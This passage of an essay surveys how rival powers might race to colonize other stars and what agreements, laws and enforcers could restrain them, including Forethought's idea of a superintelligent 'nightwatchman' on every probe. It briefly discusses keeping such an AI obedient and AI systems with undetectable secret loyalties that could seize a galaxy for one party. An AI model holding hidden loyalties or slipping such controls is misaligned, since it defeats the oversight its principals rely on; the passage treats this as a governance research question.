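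Rivalry is a more serious problem for this plan. Probes close to light speed would pass the first boundary within about a thousand years. Each unassigned shell will go to whoever launches to it first, unless someone can prevent early launches or the probes wait for a decision about who owns what they have claimed.

### The long reflection

Ord recommends that humanity hold a "long reflection" before it spreads to the stars. Once people were reasonably safe from extinction, they would take as long as they needed to work out what kind of future was worth having, and put off irreversible steps until then. If no one else were competing for the galaxies humanity could reach, a reflection of 10,000 years would lose only about one in 500,000 of them.

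It might also weaken the rivalry, if careful thought brought people closer together. Assadi gives several reasons it could. Many political disagreements may really be about facts, which better research could settle. If there are objective moral truths, people may discover them. Even if there aren't, people might reach similar values by thinking their own through. But careful thought might also leave them further apart, and the rivals would then still want the same galaxies and have better probes to reach them.

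AI might make the reflection much shorter. One of the people behind *AI 2040* writes in the discussion that humanity should by then mostly hand such questions over to AIs, but concedes that making them good enough at philosophy may be very difficult. Some commenters prefer to act on what people would want if they had thought for much longer, known as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). A common objection is that after 1,000 years of thought, a person might want things that seem alien to their present self. One commenter therefore proposes asking what that future self would do to help the present one, and acting only where many simulated versions agree.

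When there are rivals, no side can safely reflect alone, because a rival with light probes might need only 12 hours to claim everything. Everyone able to launch has to hold back for as long as the reflection lasts. If the chance of somebody breaking away were 0.1 per cent each year, a 10,000-year reflection would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of reaching its end. For a 99 per cent chance, the yearly risk would have to be about one in a million.

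To keep the risk that low, a power would have to inspect every possible launch site and stop anyone who tried to leave. A power that strong might also control the debate or refuse to let the reflection end.

Rivals could instead launch probes that wait for orders, and reflect afterwards. They would still race for shares, but they could take their time deciding how to use those shares. If they decided that nobody should have launched, each side would have to trust the other to send the order to shut down.

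## Agreements made before launch

Until someone launches, rivals can inspect and stop one another. A government that finds a hidden launcher can shut it down. Once a probe has left, anyone who wants to enforce a rule against it has to send something faster, which is impossible if the probe already flies at top speed.

Hanson wrote in 2008 that the crucial era for coordination begins when competitive colonization first becomes possible. It doesn't end with the first launch, because while industry at home is still growing or innovating quickly, a richer and more advanced fleet can overrun colonists who broke the rules. As growth slows, reprisals become harder. Once enough colonists with different aims are far enough away, threats and rewards from home can no longer influence the frontier. The first launch is therefore only an approximate deadline for agreements, but nobody can know beforehand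 how long reprisals will keep working.

Distance also makes ordinary policing too slow. In Nautilus, Torres compared it to reporting a robbery and waiting three weeks for the police. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) adds that if someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might need millions of years to find out and respond, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than use resources to punish the conqueror. The paper cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship once took from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes 17 times as long.

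### People who leave the law behind

A country can legally keep authority over its emigrants in space. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main international agreement on space, the country that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction over it and its crew, even on another celestial body. But a court can punish people only if someone can bring them before it. When a fugitive flees to another country on Earth, the government there may hand them over, but an empty star system has no government that could do this.

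In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong and colleagues expected two responses to pursuit, flight and mass expansion. Either one defeats a law that relies on later punishment. Such a law could even make matters worse by giving people who expect to break it a reason to leave before anyone can stop them. It is also unclear whether any country would have jurisdiction over a copy that a seed probe built from rock in another star system, because the copy would appear on no country's register.

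### What an agreement would save

In Dai's two-galaxy contest, each side ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy if both race, but would have 1 if they agreed to burn nothing and split the second galaxy evenly.

A promise alone wouldn't be enough. If one side kept it and the other burned a thousandth of a galaxy, the cheat would take the whole second galaxy and finish with almost 1.5 galaxies, while the honest side would finish with 0.5. The temptation is just as strong when racing wastes little. If extra burning barely improves a side's odds (an exponent r of 0.1), the agreement raises each side's total only from 0.975 to 1 galaxy, but cheating against an honest rival still wins the whole second galaxy.

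In his Forethought essay on better futures, MacAskill gives another reason to share. For a country racing to build superintelligence, a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it. The argument should appeal to most people who want a good life for themselves and their descendants. It doesn't apply to a group that values each extra galaxy as much as the last, because both options then have the same expected value.

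### When one side is readier to burn

Dai accepts that rivals might reach a deal easily, but expects the deal to favour whoever can credibly threaten to ruin everything, or to risk doing so. The threat can work without being carried out, but a cautious or altruistic side can't credibly make it.

We can use the contest to estimate how much such a threat might be worth. Suppose side A can commit itself to burning its entire half-galaxy if talks fail, while B would choose its best response. B would then burn 0.21 galaxies, leaving A with 0.71 and B with 0.59. Compared with an ordinary race, B would lose almost four times as much as A. If they bargain from those payoffs and divide the savings from an agreement equally, A gets 1.06 galaxies and B gets 0.94. If B could make the same threat, each would get 1.

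One reply to Dai is that negotiation should be easy because few parties are likely to have values like the Locusts'. Dai answers that an easy negotiation can still produce an unequal deal, which seems right.

Greenblatt's view that extra burning hardly helps suggests a better reply to A's threat. With an exponent of 0.1, A would lose 0.40 of a galaxy by carrying out the threat and B would lose only 0.07, so B would have little reason to give in. This reply works against threats to burn more than a rival, but not against threats to destroy the prize, which a side that cares about everyone's losses has the most reason to fear. That side could commit in advance to making no concessions to anyone who threatens destruction, but the commitment protects it only if its rival believes it will hold firm.

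### Four kinds of agreement

Rivals could agree not to launch for a time, divide the sky in advance, launch together, or build limits into every probe.

| Agreement | What the parties have to verify | How a cheat would gain |
|---|---|---|
| No launches for a period | that nobody has a hidden launcher and the energy to use it | a head start, permanent if probes have reached top speed |
| Shares of the sky | where each probe goes, and where its descendants go next | by settling a neighbour's stars before the neighbour arrives |
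| Joint launches | that probes carry only the agreed program, and that nobody launches separately | by hiding instructions that give the colonies to one party |
| Limits in every probe | that every probe has them and no colony can remove them | by launching a single probe without them |

A ban on launches gets harder to verify as industry grows. Accelerating one kilogram to 0.99c would take all of humanity's current power supply for hours, which nobody could hide today. A complete Dyson swarm would collect that much energy in less than two billionths of a second. Limiting industry in space may therefore be easier than watching for launches. MacAskill notes that an agreement not to seize unclaimed resources in space would lower the ceiling on industrial growth by a factor of about a billion. While probes are improving quickly, parties also have less reason to break a launch ban, because later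 probes may overtake one launched early. But when the ban expires, the race resumes unless the parties have agreed on something else.

An agreement to divide the sky works best if everyone launches at about the same time, because a cheat can then steal a star only by reaching it before the owner's probe does. The agreement is much weaker if owners leave their shares empty, since a colony near the border could take them thousands of years later.

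The nearest precedent for joint launches is probably Intelsat, the satellite project. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, member states had votes in proportion to how much they used the system, and a private American company, COMSAT, managed it for the first 15 years. Voting by use would be a poor rule for probes because it would reward whoever launched the most. Members would also have to trust the probes' software. MacAskill summarizes an analysis by Tom Davidson and colleagues, who warn that AI systems could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. If a satellite operator favoured one member, the others could take their business elsewhere, but they might not discover that a probe was disloyal until after it had taken a galaxy.

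### A watchman on every probe

Forethought develops the idea of built-in limits from a suggestion in *AI 2040*'s supplement on space governance. Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a "nightwatchman", a superintelligent AI that enforces a short universal code. The code would protect property and forbid destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale.

After landing, the watchman would monitor the colony's factories and new AI systems so that nobody became strong enough to overpower it. It would let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it and obeyed any rules against racing. Settlers would otherwise govern themselves, though they could also ask it to enforce contracts with people in other star systems.

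Slow probes and those that can't copy themselves might not need a watchman, but the first probe that could win a race has to carry one, because settlers might outrun or overpower a watchman sent later. Forethought therefore suggests delaying expansion until people have thought carefully about the code and know what dangers it has to cover.

The watchmen would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Even if each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever failing, there would be a 22 per cent chance of at least one failure among the Milky Way's 250 billion stars. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software might be good enough. These methods are most convincing for keeping a fixed program intact, and it is less clear that they could keep a superintelligence obedient while it learned enough to control a growing colony.

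Forethought also points out that if every colony used the same design, a flaw in it would affect them all at once. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw, using a single design carries a 1 per cent chance that every watchman is flawed. With 100 independent designs, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is flawed, but the flaws would probably affect only a few per cent of colonies. A mixture of designs is safer if a flaw only lets settlers steal a nearby star, while a single design is safer if one rogue colony could destroy the galaxy.

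Forethought admits that the plan would lock in a code and require extensive surveillance. Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the watchmen would enforce only the narrow code. To limit these drawbacks, the watchmen could switch themselves off once settlers had claimed every reachable star and cosmic expansion had separated the galaxies. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer reach the others, but extreme suffering within a galaxy would still be possible.

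### What the law covers now

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The ban has no distance limit, so it seems to cover other stars, but the treaty has no specific rules about launching toward them, dividing them up or policing them. Any party can withdraw on a year's notice.

*Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, a set of notes for lawyers, says that states have to authorize and supervise what private groups do in space. The 1979 Moon Agreement proposed an international system for using lunar resources, but the major spacefaring countries haven't ratified it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty names the Moon, so the Stimson Center goes too far when it writes that no treaty in force governs activities there.

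In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets American companies own the resources they extract in space, but not the asteroid or planet those resources came from. This distinction makes sense for a small mine, but it would mean very little for a seed probe that turned a whole planet into factories. The law has no separate rules for other star systems.

The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that the United States introduced in 2020, treat mining as compatible with Article II. They cover the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, but don't mention other stars. *One Small Step* (Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen, 2023) found that even on the Moon, the Accords do little to settle conflicts between scientific research and mining, for example over water ice near the poles.

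ChinaTalk's *Race for Space Law* describes how the United States seeks agreements outside the United Nations when talks there fail, while China turns to joint projects such as the International Lunar Research Station. In 2025 and 2026, politics seems to have changed more than the law. Freeman (2025) finds that rivalry between the great powers has upended the norms countries used to follow in space policy. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research (2025) predicts that China will reach the Moon by 2030, before the United States returns, and strongly recommends that Washington work out what legal order it wants there. These disputes about the Moon leave the rules for other stars as vague as before.

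MacAskill thinks small additions to new laws could matter later. A law or treaty could require international agreement before anyone travelled beyond the Solar System or claimed resources there. Or it could allow only trips that inspectors had confirmed were for science. Restrictions could start only after a trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. They could also expire after a fixed time, as Thomas Jefferson wanted all laws to do after 19 years, or after a certain amount of computing had been done.

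According to MacAskill, space policymakers don't seriously discuss such proposals, presumably because they consider rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years extremely unlikely. This may make a clause about other stars easier to pass, since hardly anyone would lose by it yet. But if nobody cared about the clause when they signed it, it may be easy to discard once a launch becomes possible.

### Catastrophes that spread between stars

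An agreement that only divided space fairly could still leave the risk of a galaxy-wide catastrophe. Jordan Stone argues that many independent settlements would make such a catastrophe more likely. One possible cause is vacuum decay. If empty space isn't in its lowest-energy state, a violent enough experiment might create a bubble of lower-energy space that expanded at the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached. Other possible causes include self-copying weapons and extremely harmful ideas that spread from one society to another.

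More settlements protect a civilization against local disasters, but Ord points out that they also create more opportunities to cause a disaster that affects them all. If each of 100 billion systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of causing one, the total risk would be about 10 per cent per century, and at least one such disaster would be almost certain within 10,000 years.

This calculation assumes that vacuum decay is physically possible. If it isn't, the number of settlements makes no difference. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately. Stone's estimate of the chance that catastrophes of this general kind are real and could destroy a galactic civilization varies between 20 and 70 per cent.

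Stone suggests that the danger would shrink if settlements were less powerful, more alike or fewer. An enforcer could limit how many stars anyone owned, for example, or every system could run the same AI. People could also send machines to gather resources without founding independent societies. An enforcer might become corrupt, though, and Stone worries that its powers would conflict with free will. Stone also has some hope that advanced societies will come to share moral goals. For now, Stone considers work on AI alignment more useful than any detailed plan for the galaxy.

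### Hanson on the cost of control

The political scientist Daniel Deudney goes further than Stone. He would prohibit space colonization but allow activities that help protect the Earth, according to *Dark Skies* (2020), a Centauri Dreams review of his book. Crawford replies in *Brightening the Skies* (2022) that better institutions could reduce the risks. A prohibition would also need strong institutions. One participant in the discussion *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government* says that only a world government could enforce a worldwide ban on settling Mars.

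Hanson fears a government powerful enough to prevent the race. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on Overcoming Bias, he expects a future world government to regulate competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies would threaten all these policies, and a single group of descendants that escaped and kept expanding could undo every earlier success. To prevent the race permanently, a government would therefore have to control all its descendants. Hanson thinks it would be strongly tempted to ban settlement beyond a few star systems that it could manage.

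In *Our Likely Future Filter*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson names a stable, restrictive world government as the biggest long-run obstacle to reaching the stars. He thinks a government is unlikely to let colonists leave but constrain them forever, because that seems "crazy hard".

Forethought's watchman is a plan for doing that. The watchman decides on the spot, which answers one of Hanson's reasons, that colonies can't wait for distant approval. But one failure might still be enough. A reader of Hanson's post makes a similar point about a ban on leaving, noting that thousands of people a year escape even from North Korea. Launching a seed probe takes far more industry than crossing a border, so a government might catch nearly everyone who tried. But it would have to keep doing so for as long as anyone wanted to leave.
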